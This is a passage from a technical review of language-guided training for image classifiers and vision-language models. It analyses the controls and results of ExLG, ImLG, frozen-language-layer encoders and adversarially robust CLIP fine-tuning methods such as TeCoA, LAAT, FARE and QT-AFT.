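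All four models that Lee and Hwang tested improved on every benchmark, though sometimes by very little. With LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.9% to 47.0%, and accuracy on a test of basic visual skills rose from 59.2% to 62.5%, but accuracy on documents rose only from 22.3% to 22.5%. The training did not include Deng and colleagues' misleading texts, yet accuracy with such texts rose from 32.1% to 42.3%, while accuracy on the unaltered questions stayed at about 78%. Deng and colleagues got a much larger gain by training on misleading texts directly, although they used a different model.

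The trained models also paid more attention to the image, but this is weak evidence that they rely on it, because Selvaraju and colleagues tried to correct language bias through attention and failed. The results with misleading text are better evidence.

Lee and Hwang compared their choice of examples with an uninformative control, but did not do the same for their choice of tokens. The table compares their versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B on open-ended questions (MM-Vet), multiple-choice questions (MMBench) and two measures of hallucination, for which lower is better.

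| | MM-Vet | MMBench | Captions with absent objects | Hallucinated answers (MMHal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 28.6 | 65.5 | 52.9% | 71.3% |
| Random 70% of examples | 27.3 | 56.0 | 53.1% | 71.3% |
| 70% with the highest gain | 32.3 | 57.6 | 52.1% | 63.5% |
| The same 70%, selected tokens only | 32.7 | 66.3 | 47.0% | 62.8% |

Choosing examples by their gain clearly beat choosing them at random on MM-Vet and MMHal. This may be partly because the method changed the mix of tasks. It kept 98.4% of the examples from a dataset about reading text in images but only 44.2% of those from GQA, a dataset of questions about scenes, whereas a random choice keeps the original proportions. Choosing at random within each dataset would have separated the effect of gain from that of the task mix. Lee and Hwang also write that choosing examples alone beat full training on all four benchmarks in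 their summary table, but by their own figures it did so on only two, and the MMBench score fell by about 8 points.

Selecting tokens raised the MMBench score back above that of full training and accounted for most of the fall in captions that mention absent objects. However, this step lacks a control. Computing the loss on a random two thirds of the tokens would also change how closely the model fits its training data, and Shrestha and colleagues' experiment showed that such a change can raise a score by itself. Without that run, we can't attribute the gain to the visual information in the selected tokens.

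## One language signal tested on bias, texture and adversarial attack

Gowda and colleagues tested two methods of language guidance on six kinds of problem, while most papers on the subject try one method on one kind of failure. The six are ordinary accuracy, distribution shift, shortcuts, reliance on texture, adversarial attack and continual learning, in which a network learns in stages and tends to forget the earlier ones. Both methods combine an ordinary image classifier, usually a ResNet-18, with a small language model that is frozen, meaning its weights don't change during training. Neither method needs captions for individual images.

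### ExLG: copying the similarities between class descriptions

Explicit Language Guidance (ExLG) uses one written description per class. The frozen language model turns each description into an embedding. For a batch of $N$ images, let $S^v_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$, and $S^l_{ij}$ the similarity between the descriptions of their classes. The loss is

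$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \frac{\lambda}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(S^v_{ij}-S^l_{ij}\big)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss.

Take a batch of one cat, one dog and one truck:

| Pair | Descriptions | Images | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Cat and truck | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Dog and truck | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Each pair occurs twice among the nine entries, and the other three entries add nothing because they compare an image with itself. The result is therefore 2 × 0.51 / 9, or about 0.113. With the $\lambda$ of 15 that Gowda and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, this term adds 1.7 to the loss. Training reduces this term mainly by moving the cat's features towards the dog's and away from the truck's.

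Two images of the same class share a description, so their target similarity is always 1, and that part of the loss only repeats the labels. The language contributes the similarities between different classes. Waterbirds has two classes, so details in the descriptions, such as webbed feet, can affect the classifier only through one number, the similarity between the two texts.

### ImLG: passing image features through a language model

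Implicit Language Guidance (ImLG) uses no text. A trainable linear layer compresses the ResNet's final features to 384 numbers, which pass through the frozen layers of the language model. A second trainable layer converts the output back to the classifier's input size. Training uses only the classification loss.

Gowda and colleagues suggest that the language layers act as an attention filter that directs the model to the relevant parts of the image, but this is unlikely because their ImLG set-up presents each image as a single token. Attention in a language model mixes information between tokens, with weights that sum to 1, so a single token always gets a weight of 1. The language layers still transform the 384 numbers, but they can't weigh one region of the image against another. If the activation maps of ImLG models focus better on the object, the trainable layers before the language model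 must have learned to do that.

Both methods are cheap. On CelebA they added less than 3% to the training time, and ExLG needs no language model after training.

### Results on shortcuts

In the skewed CelebA task, the classifier predicts gender, and most of the blond people in the training data are women. The table gives accuracy for each group.

| | Ordinary training | ExLG | ImLG |
|---|---|---|---|
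| Waterbirds on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Landbirds on land | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Blonde women | 92.2% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| Non-blonde women | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Non-blonde men | 94.7% | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| Blond men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |

Both methods improved results for every group, including those where the shortcut gives the right answer. On CelebA they also reduced reliance on hair colour. The gap between blonde and non-blonde women fell from 64.5 points to 47.5 with ExLG and to 43.0 with ImLG.

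On Waterbirds, by the same measure, guidance did not make the models less dependent on background when classifying waterbirds. Moving a waterbird from water to land lowered accuracy by 64.4 points for the ordinary classifier, 65.3 for the ExLG model and 66.7 for the ImLG model. The guided models recognised more waterbirds on both backgrounds, but even ImLG's 20.2% accuracy for waterbirds on land is far below the 50% expected from guessing. For landbirds, the gap between backgrounds narrowed by 4 to 5 points. Petryk and colleagues did much better with ordinary training of a larger network.

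Neither method helped much against a shortcut based on colour. When each CIFAR-10 class had its own tint in training, accuracy on differently tinted images was 16.5% with ordinary training, 18.2% with ExLG and 18.5% with ImLG, compared with 10% for random guessing.

### Ordinary accuracy, distribution shift, texture and forgetting

Outside the shortcut tests, ExLG was clearly the better method.

| | Ordinary training | ExLG | ImLG |
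|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, a fifth of the training images | 79.6% | 84.8% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 58.7% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| Artistic renditions, after training on TinyImageNet | 10.6% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 classes learned in stages | 44.8% | 54.8% | 47.6% |

ExLG gained 4.4 points on artistic renditions but also 6.9 points on ordinary TinyImageNet images, so part of the first gain may reflect higher accuracy in general. Gowda and colleagues did not report effective robustness, the measure Fang and colleagues used to account for differences in ordinary accuracy.

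To test reliance on texture, they repainted TinyImageNet pictures in other styles while keeping the objects' shapes. As the repainting got stronger, models trained with either method lost less accuracy than models trained the ordinary way. On pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a car with the surface of a keyboard, the guided models classified by shape more often.

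The last row of the table is for a network that also rehearses a small store of earlier images. ExLG added only 1.2 points to ER-ACE, a better rehearsal method that reaches 65.2% by itself. When the network instead learned the same classes in six picture styles, one after another, ExLG helped with all four continual-learning methods. ImLG lowered accuracy with three of them and made almost no difference with the fourth.

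### A ten-step attack on undefended models

Gowda and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 models with ten steps of PGD at several perturbation budgets and graphed the results without giving the numbers. ExLG was more accurate than ordinary training at every budget. ImLG was the least accurate of the three at small budgets and the most accurate at large ones. They interpret this as resilience to stronger attacks.

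None of these models had adversarial training. Models without it normally have almost no robustness, as Schlarmann and colleagues' attack on CLIP showed. A perfect attacker would never do worse with a larger budget, and at 128/255 it could turn every picture the same grey. If an undefended model keeps an advantage as the budget grows, a likely explanation is that the attack isn't using the extra budget.

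This could happen in at least two ways. The attack's steps may be too small to use the whole budget. With a fixed step of 2/255, for example, ten steps can move a pixel by at most 20/255, however large the budget. Gowda and colleagues don't report their step size. With ImLG in particular, PGD also has to compute its gradients through the frozen language layers, and those layers may make the gradients small or misleading without making the model harder to fool.

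AutoAttack would help separate these explanations. Its version of PGD adjusts its own step size, which would remove the step-size problem. If the gradient-free Square Attack still did more damage than PGD, the gradients PGD used were probably unreliable. An adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence, would be a stronger test. Against ImLG, it could try to change the ResNet's features as much as possible before they reach the language layers. It could also attack ImLG with adversarial examples created on the ordinary classifier.

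At small budgets, where the changes are hardest to notice, ImLG did worse than no guidance. ExLG's lead is more consistent, but it needs the same checks. There is better evidence for putting text into adversarial fine-tuning itself.

### Whether the descriptions' meaning mattered

Gowda and colleagues ran uninformative controls for ExLG on three tasks, but not on the adversarial test. The right-hand column covers the task with six picture styles, using rehearsal.

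| | CIFAR-10 | Skewed CelebA | Six styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 61.3% | 24.2% |
| Language model with random weights | 91.1% | 67.3% | 22.3% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 93.1% | 68.9% | 24.8% |
| Class names only | 95.0% | 70.0% | 26.3% |
| Full descriptions | 95.1% | 72.1% | 27.7% |

They conclude that the gains come from the content of the descriptions, not from regularisation alone. The six-style task supports this well, since correct descriptions added 3.6 points there and shuffled ones added 0.6. On CIFAR-10, wrong descriptions hurt performance more than correct ones improved it.

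On CelebA, by contrast, shuffled descriptions produced 7.6 of the 10.8 points gained, and a language model with random weights produced 6.0. The shuffled control also has a problem here, because the task has only two classes. Swapping the descriptions of men and women leaves the similarity between them unchanged, so the ExLG loss does not change either. If Gowda and colleagues shuffled them that way, the 3.3-point difference between the shuffled and correct versions can only be random variation between runs. If they shuffled the descriptions image by image, the control also destroyed the label information in the loss, which makes it a different test.

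They also mention a control whose target similarity is 1 between an image and itself and 0 otherwise, but report no results for it. A more useful control would set the target to 1 within a class and to the same constant for every pair of different classes. This would remove all the information the loss gets from language while keeping what it gets from the labels.

ExLG did not benefit from a text encoder that had also been trained on images. Its accuracy fell to 70.5% on CelebA and 25.5% on the six styles when Gowda and colleagues replaced the language model with CLIP's text encoder.

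*TextTeacher* (2026) uses a similar extra loss, with targets from a frozen text encoder that is needed only during training. It reports better accuracy and transfer, especially when some training labels are wrong, and larger gains than when another image model is the guide.

### The optimiser and the extra layers

Besides its language weights, ImLG differs from ordinary training in its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It uses AdamW instead of SGD. It also has 14.5 million trainable weights instead of 11.2 million.

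Ordinary training with AdamW reached only 58.0% on CelebA, so the optimiser does not explain ImLG's 75.9%. But it may explain why ImLG scored lower on CIFAR-10 than ordinary training with SGD (93.4% against 94.8%), since ordinary training with AdamW reached only 92.3%. The drop on CIFAR-100 may have the same cause, but Gowda and colleagues did not repeat the comparison there.

ExLG's gains also depended on the optimiser. Its lead on CelebA was 10.8 points with SGD but 4.8 with AdamW, and on CIFAR-10 with AdamW it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, may also have affected the comparisons on CelebA and Waterbirds, where it was 0.1 for ordinary training and 0.03 for ExLG.

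For the extra layers, Gowda and colleagues ran three controls on CelebA, each with three random seeds:

| | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.3% | 1.2 |
| The two linear layers without the language model | 62.3% | 2.8 |
| Frozen language layers with random weights | 57.4% | 8.1 |
| Frozen language layers with shuffled weights | 70.9% | 0.1 |
| ImLG | 75.9% | 1.8 |

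Shuffling the pretrained weights destroys what the model learned about language but keeps the weights' overall size and spread. The shuffled version still produced 9.7 points of ImLG's 14.6-point gain. About two thirds of the gain therefore didn't depend on knowledge of language, and the remaining 4.9 points are the best evidence that such knowledge helped.

The random weights are a poor control because their results vary by 8 points, which suggests that training was unstable. Removing the language model is also a limited control, because it leaves two linear layers in a row. These can do no more than one linear layer, so the control lacks the nonlinear steps that the language layers add. A small trained nonlinear layer in the same place would have been a better comparison.

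### Earlier experiments with frozen language layers

Running images through a frozen language model predates ImLG. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) cut images into small patches and fed them to GPT-2, a language model, as if they were words. They trained only the input and output layers and a few other weights, about 0.1% of the total. On CIFAR-10 the frozen model reached 68.2%, against 61.7% with random weights and 72.5% with weights from image training. Most of the accuracy came without pretraining, but language training added 6.5 points. A larger version reached 72.1%, slightly better than the 70.3% of a small transformer trained in full.

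The comparison with full training did not hold up when Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated it with a wide range of learning rates in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*. Lu and colleagues had mostly used one learning rate.

| CIFAR-10 | Random starting weights | Language-trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 61.8% | 66.3% |
| Fully trained | 77.8% | 77.7% |

Language training still helped among frozen models, but training the whole network was better by more than 11 points, and the language weights then made no difference. On a harder version of the task, which presents the image one pixel at a time, a fully trained network scored 67.8% with the language weights and 62.0% without them.

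The closest predecessor of ImLG is *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which added one frozen block from LLaMA, a much larger language model, to the end of an image network. Each image patch stayed a separate token, so attention could select between regions, which it can't do in ImLG. ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.1% to 80.7%. Replacing the block with a small trained nonlinear layer gave 80.4%, half of the gain.

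Pang, Xie and colleagues also tried a block with random starting weights, which scored only 76.9%. But they trained that block and kept LLaMA's frozen, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from the effect of freezing. Freezing had an effect of its own, because accuracy fell to 78.9% when they trained the LLaMA block too.

Their results also depended on the size of the language model. In shorter training runs, a block from a model with 6.7 billion parameters raised accuracy from 75.3% to 76.3%, while blocks from models with 125 million and 350 million parameters lowered it to about 71.6%. ImLG's language model has only 22.7 million parameters. The two smallest models needed a lower learning rate to train at all, which may explain some of the drop, but the pattern is consistent with ImLG's drops in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

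Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained LLM is a Semantic-Aware and Generalizable Segmentation Booster*, inserted a frozen LLaMA layer into networks that outline lesions and other structures in medical images. In a U-Net, a standard network for this task, the average overlap between predicted and true outlines across four sets of images rose from 78.3% to 80.6%, but an identical layer trained from random weights reached 80.2%. In a smaller network, the frozen layer raised the average from 79.4% to 80.6%, and the randomly started layer raised it to only 79.7%. An extra layer without language pretraining therefore accounts for most of the gain in the U-Net but little of it in the smaller network. As in the ImageNet experiment, the randomly started layer was trainable, so the comparison does not directly test a frozen layer without language pretraining.

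*LM4LV* (2024) did run that test for removing noise from images. A frozen language model with random weights produced no meaningful images, but the experiment used only one set of random weights.

Language model weights can also hinder learning from images. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) started an image encoder from the weights of a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and trained it on captions. Its image features were no stronger than those of an encoder trained from scratch. The paper suggests that a network learns less from the picture when it can already predict much of the caption from the preceding words, which resembles the effect of language priors in visual question answering.

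## Class names as targets in adversarial training

Undefended CLIP models fail under attack, but ordinary adversarial training can destroy their ability to recognise classes outside the training set. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) used the names of the training classes to limit this damage. Its method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), became the standard baseline. LAAT (2023) used class names differently, and FARE (2024) used no text. These older results come from networks much smaller than today's, and newer methods have built on them.

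### Why ordinary adversarial training breaks the link with text

An ordinary classifier ends in a layer that holds a vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. The layer scores each class by taking the dot product of $w_k$ with the image's features, which come from the image encoder $\phi$. The training labels are "one-hot", meaning 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, so they don't indicate what a class is called or what it resembles. Adversarial training changes $\phi$ and the class vectors $w_k$ together.

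The loss depends only on the scores, and many different embeddings produce the same scores. If training applied the same rotation $R$ to every image embedding and every class vector, nothing would change:

$$R\phi(x)\cdot Rw_k = \phi(x)\cdot w_k.$$

The classifier would be as accurate and robust as before on its training classes. But zero-shot classification compares image embeddings with text embeddings, which would not have rotated. In two dimensions, suppose an image and the text "waterbird" both have the embedding (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn would move the image to (−0.8, 0.6), and its similarity to "waterbird" would fall from 1 to 0.

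Real training doesn't rotate all the embeddings so neatly, but the loss still lets image embeddings drift away from the text embeddings. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, describes the result as a collapse of the space that images and texts share.

### Pulling attacked images towards their class text

TeCoA replaces the movable class vectors with fixed text embeddings. For each ImageNet class, CLIP's text encoder $\psi$ embeds a short text $t_k$ such as "This is a photo of a cat". For an attacked image $z$ of class $y$, the loss is

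$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. PGD uses this same loss to generate the attacks.

Suppose there are two classes and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01. A picture of a cat has a similarity of 0.30 to the cat text and 0.25 to the dog text. Dividing the difference by $\tau$ gives 5, so the probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 99.3%. An attack changes the similarities to 0.26 and 0.29. Dividing the new difference by $\tau$ gives −3, so the probability of "cat" falls to 4.7% and the loss rises from 0.007 to 3.05. Training on the attacked picture moves its embedding towards the embedding of the cat text and away from that of the dog text, while the text embeddings stay fixed.

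Mao and colleagues trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), they used two PGD steps per image and ten passes through the data. Their model's robust accuracy averaged more than 31 points higher than the original CLIP's across ImageNet and 15 datasets that the model had not trained on.

The original CLIP has almost no robust accuracy, so this gain shows that adversarial training on one dataset can protect a model on others, but it does not show that the class names were responsible. The same study has more direct evidence about the names. Mao and colleagues adapted CLIP both by fine-tuning its weights and by visual prompt tuning, which learns a small addition to the input instead. Prompt tuning worked better than fine-tuning without text guidance, but fine-tuning worked better when text guidance was added. This fits the explanation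 above, because fine-tuning can more easily break the link between images and texts, and fixed text targets limit this.

### How changed training settings improved TeCoA

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the original TeCoA model, then trained another from the same small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. For the new model, they used ten PGD steps and two passes over the training data instead of two steps and ten passes, so each image still received 20 attack steps. They also changed the optimiser from SGD to AdamW, but kept the same loss and perturbation limit of 1/255.

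| | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 1/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.2% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 0.3% |
| TeCoA, original settings | 54.6% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 38.2% |
| TeCoA, new settings | 70.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 38.2% |

On ImageNet, the new settings raised clean accuracy by 15.7 points and robust accuracy by 17.4. The robustness gain did not carry over to the other datasets, where clean accuracy rose by 2.8 points and robust accuracy did not change. At larger perturbation budgets, the new model was slightly less robust than the original on those datasets, with robust accuracy of 26.6% against 27.1% at 2/255.

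A new method may therefore beat the original TeCoA model on ImageNet because it was trained with better settings. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* avoids this problem by retraining TeCoA with the new settings before comparing other methods with it.

### Spreading crowded class texts apart

*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses only the text encoder from CLIP. Its method, LAAT, trains a separate image network to match the class texts, which serve as fixed anchors. After training, the network can recognise new classes by comparing images with the anchors for the new class names. If the anchor for "tiger" is near the anchor for "lion", a network that learned to recognise attacked images of lions may also recognise attacked images of tigers.

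Training with CLIP's text embeddings worked badly at first because the embeddings were too close together. The average cosine similarity between two CIFAR-100 class texts ranged from 0.70 to 0.78, depending on the version of CLIP. Even random sentences from Wikipedia had highly similar embeddings.

Li and colleagues first trained the network to maximise the similarity between each attacked image and its anchor. The 100 anchors had an average similarity of 0.76 to one another, so a network that ignored the image and always produced the centre of the cluster would have an average similarity of about 0.87 to the correct anchor, out of a possible 1. Learning to tell the classes apart would raise that figure only slightly. Anchors this close together also leave less room for error under attack. Two anchors with a similarity of 0.76 are about 40° apart, so an embedding that starts on one becomes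 closer to the other after turning about 20° towards it.

LAAT spreads the anchors out by finding the centre of the cluster and measuring the angle $\theta_i$ between the centre and each anchor. With $\theta_{\max}$ as the largest of these angles, each anchor moves directly away from the centre to the angle

$$\theta_i' = 90^\circ\cdot\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\max}}.$$

If the farthest anchor is 45° from the centre, every angle doubles, so an anchor at 30° moves to 60°. The anchors then fill half of the sphere, and close neighbours mostly stay close. With one version of CLIP, this lowered the average similarity from 0.76 to 0.20 (an angle of about 79°). New classes go through the same expansion, using $\theta_{\max}$ from training.

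LAAT also replaces the simple similarity objective with cross-entropy, which only requires an image to be closer to its own anchor than to the others. It adds a smoothness term that rewards the network for giving an image similar embeddings before and after an attack. Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time on CIFAR-FS, where the network has to choose among five classes it was not trained on, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They attacked the network with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

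| | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original text anchors | 41.9% | 27.9% |
| Spread-out anchors | 47.0% | 32.7% |
| Spread-out anchors and cross-entropy | 54.0% | 37.7% |
| Full LAAT, with the smoothness term | 55.6% | 40.1% |

Against the stronger AutoAttack, full LAAT scored 36.5%. Cross-entropy helped as much as spreading the anchors. It might have solved much of the crowding problem alone, but Li and colleagues did not try it with the original anchors.

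Li and colleagues also tested anchors without language, placed as far apart as possible regardless of meaning. These anchors give no way to name a new class, so the network received one example picture of each class instead. It scored 47.6% on clean images and 32.8% under attack. Li and colleagues compare this with full LAAT and credit the text encoder with the difference, but they do not report whether this run also used cross-entropy and the smoothness term. Spread-out text anchors without those additions scored almost the same, 47.0% and 32.7%. The text let the network recognise new classes without example pictures, but the experiment doesn't establish that it also made the network more robust.

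Li and colleagues suggest that crowding may also explain why TeCoA failed against larger perturbations. They trained both methods on ImageNet at 8/255 and attacked the models at the same budget on ten other datasets. With networks of the same size, LAAT averaged 19.9% accuracy under attack and TeCoA 1.7%. But they trained TeCoA with its original code and LAAT with a recipe for robust image networks. Schlarmann and colleagues later trained TeCoA at 4/255 with their own settings and a larger CLIP model, without spreading the class texts. It reached 44.3% on ImageNet at that budget. Crowded texts therefore do not prevent robustness at 4/255, although none of these studies ran the same test at 8/255.

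The temperature may matter as much as the crowding. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which would make the two probabilities in the cat example 51.2% and 49.3% instead of 99.3% and 4.7%. Lowering the temperature to 0.03 cut LAAT's accuracy under attack from 40.1% to 32.5%.

### Holding image features in place without text

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither class names nor labels. It keeps a frozen copy of CLIP's original image encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and trains the new encoder to give an attacked image the embedding that the original gave the clean one:

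$$L = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

If the original image's embedding is (3, 4) and the attacked image's is (4, 2), FARE's loss is 1² + 2² = 5. If the attacked image's embedding is (6, 8), FARE's loss is 25, although the direction is the same as the original's and TeCoA's loss would not change. This makes FARE better suited to captioning models, which take in the raw embedding.

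TeCoA also trains against attacks meant to make the model confuse one ImageNet class with another, while FARE trains against attacks meant to move the embedding as far as possible in any direction.

Schlarmann and colleagues proved that holding the image embedding in place also protects its similarity to every possible text $t$, whether or not the text describes an ImageNet class:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\ \le\ \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}.$$

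If the original embedding has a length of 20 and the new one lies within 0.2 of it, no similarity can change by more than 0.02. In practice, FARE trained at 2/255 moved the embeddings of clean images much further, by an average squared distance of 32.7, or a distance of roughly 5.7. At a length of 20, the formula would then allow a change of 0.57, far more than the 0.05 that separates cat from dog in the example. The theorem explains the aim of FARE's loss, but only experiments can show whether the loss works.

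For TeCoA the squared distance was 236.9, about seven times that for FARE. This measure also includes changes in length, which don't affect classification, and FARE is trained directly to keep the distance small, so the comparison favours FARE.

### TeCoA and FARE at equal settings

For the main comparison, Schlarmann and colleagues applied both methods to the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, with the same training images, attack steps, optimiser and number of passes.

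| | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, 2/255 | 13 other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
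| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA was better on ImageNet, where it had the advantage of labels. On the other datasets, FARE kept about 7 points more clean accuracy at either training budget. Results for robust accuracy were more mixed. Among models trained at 2/255, TeCoA led by 0.5 points under attack at 2/255 and by 6.5 points at 4/255.

A larger training budget increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, so it also makes sense to compare models with similar clean accuracy. On the 13 datasets, clean accuracy was 61.1% for FARE trained at 4/255 and 60.0% for TeCoA trained at 2/255. FARE was 2.3 points more accurate under attack at 2/255 and 5.4 points more accurate at 4/255.

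The PCAM dataset inflates some of these averages. It contains tissue images in only two classes, so guessing gives about 50%. FARE trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on it without an attack and 50.2% under attack at both budgets, which is what a model would score if it gave the same answer every time. An attack can't fool such a model, even though it is useless as a classifier. Without PCAM, FARE's 0.5-point lead over TeCoA among models trained at 4/255 and attacked at 4/255 shrinks to less than 0.1 points, and its 5.4-point lead at similar clean accuracy shrinks to 3.1 points.

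The shared settings may also suit FARE better than TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by training FARE models and comparing their results, including the averages on these same 13 datasets. In tests with the smaller CLIP model, a learning rate ten times as high lowered FARE's average clean accuracy on those datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. They checked that the chosen settings worked better for TeCoA than the original ones, but did not show that they were the best for TeCoA. Part of the 7-point gap in clean accuracy could therefore come from tuning.

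### Whether class names cause overfitting

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, warn that applying adversarial fine-tuning directly to CLIP may lead to overfitting. *Navigating the Trade-off* treats TeCoA's loss of clean accuracy as a sign of overfitting. Overfitting usually means that a model does well on its training images but worse on new images of the same classes. TeCoA trained at 2/255 instead specialised in the training classes. Its clean accuracy on new images of the ImageNet classes was 5.3 points above the original CLIP's, but its average on the 13 other datasets fell by 13.1 points.

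Clean accuracy on individual datasets helps to show how far the class names were responsible. Both fine-tuned models in this table trained at 2/255.

| | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 59.6% | 58.4% | 59.7% |
| Pet breeds | 93.2% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 50.1% | 70.5% |
| Flower species | 79.2% | 51.8% | 70.6% |
| Aircraft types | 31.8% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
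| Satellite images | 62.6% | 26.1% | 25.4% |

TeCoA lost almost no accuracy on sketches, which share their classes with ImageNet. It lost much more than FARE on cars, flowers and aircraft, where the model has to make finer distinctions than most ImageNet labels do. TeCoA pulls every picture labelled "sports car" towards the same text, whatever the make, and its loss does not penalise the encoder for discarding the differences. Captions could describe some of these differences, and later methods use captions in place of class names.

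But the class names do not explain all of the lost accuracy. Accuracy on satellite images fell just as much with FARE, which was trained without class names, so a more likely cause there is adversarial training itself or the choice of ImageNet photographs. TeCoA also lost 13 points on pet breeds, although ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. Averaged over the 13 datasets, FARE lost 6.1 points of clean accuracy, nearly half of TeCoA's loss.

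TeCoA recognised fewer clean images than FARE across the 13 datasets, but attacks overturned a smaller share of its correct answers. Its average robust accuracy at 2/255 was 73% of its average clean accuracy, compared with 64% for FARE, so the specialisation did not make TeCoA's remaining abilities more fragile.

### What the text contributed

FARE shows that adversarial fine-tuning can carry over to new datasets even when it uses no text. It still depends on language indirectly, because the features it preserves come from CLIP's original training on captioned images, and the tests use class texts to classify. Unlike one-hot training, TeCoA and FARE both use a fixed reference that keeps the images aligned with CLIP's texts. TeCoA uses the embeddings of 1,000 class names, and FARE uses the original embedding of each training image.

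The comparison can't show whether class names themselves are harmful, because FARE both removes them and constrains the features. Its advantage in clean accuracy could come entirely from the constraint. Combining class names with such a constraint would help separate the two effects, and Wang and colleagues' method does something similar by also matching the original model's predictions. A later section covers that method and the comparison under matched settings in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026).

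A more direct test of the text's role would keep TeCoA's loss but replace each class's text embedding with the average of CLIP's original embeddings of that class's images. These targets would group the training images in the same way and keep them close to their original embeddings without using the class names. If the model did as well on new datasets, the names would have served only as convenient fixed targets. None of these studies reports this test.

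## Captions in place of class names in adversarial training

TeCoA trains CLIP to match an attacked picture of a sports car with the words "sports car", whatever else the picture shows. A caption could also mention the car's colour, the street and the people beside it. If the training attack targets the match with all of these details, the encoder has to protect more of what it can recognise, including things that ImageNet has no class for. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (July 2025) tested this idea with QT-AFT, which adds captions to FARE's feature-matching loss.

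Two methods from 2026 also use richer text than class names. SAFT gives each class several descriptions, and AdvFLYP replaces ImageNet with web images and their accompanying texts. All three methods change more than the text, so their gains could also come from more varied images, a different loss or a term that limits changes to the image features.

### An attack on the whole caption

QT-AFT first uses a vision-language model, InternVL-2.5-8B, to describe every ImageNet training image in about 50 words, roughly the limit of CLIP's text encoder. One caption describes a small black dog with a red collar, standing on grass near a pond full of ducks. Generating the captions took about ten days on two GPUs, while the fine-tuning took about ten hours on one.

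For an attacked version $z_i$ of image $x_i$ with caption $t_i$, in a batch of 128 images, the loss is

$$L_i = \|\phi(z_i)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\|_2^2 - \lambda\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_j))/\tau}}.$$

The left-hand term is FARE's loss. The right-hand term is large when the attacked image no longer matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch. Its weight $\lambda$ is 10. If an attack moves the embedding by a squared distance of 5 and lowers the probability of the right caption to 40%, the loss is 5 + 10 × 0.92 = 14.2. Training lowers this loss on images that were attacked to raise it.

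To compare attacks, the researchers ran each one on 10,000 ImageNet images and measured how similar each attacked image remained to the original image, its class name and its caption.

| Attack | Original image | Class name | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| TeCoA | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
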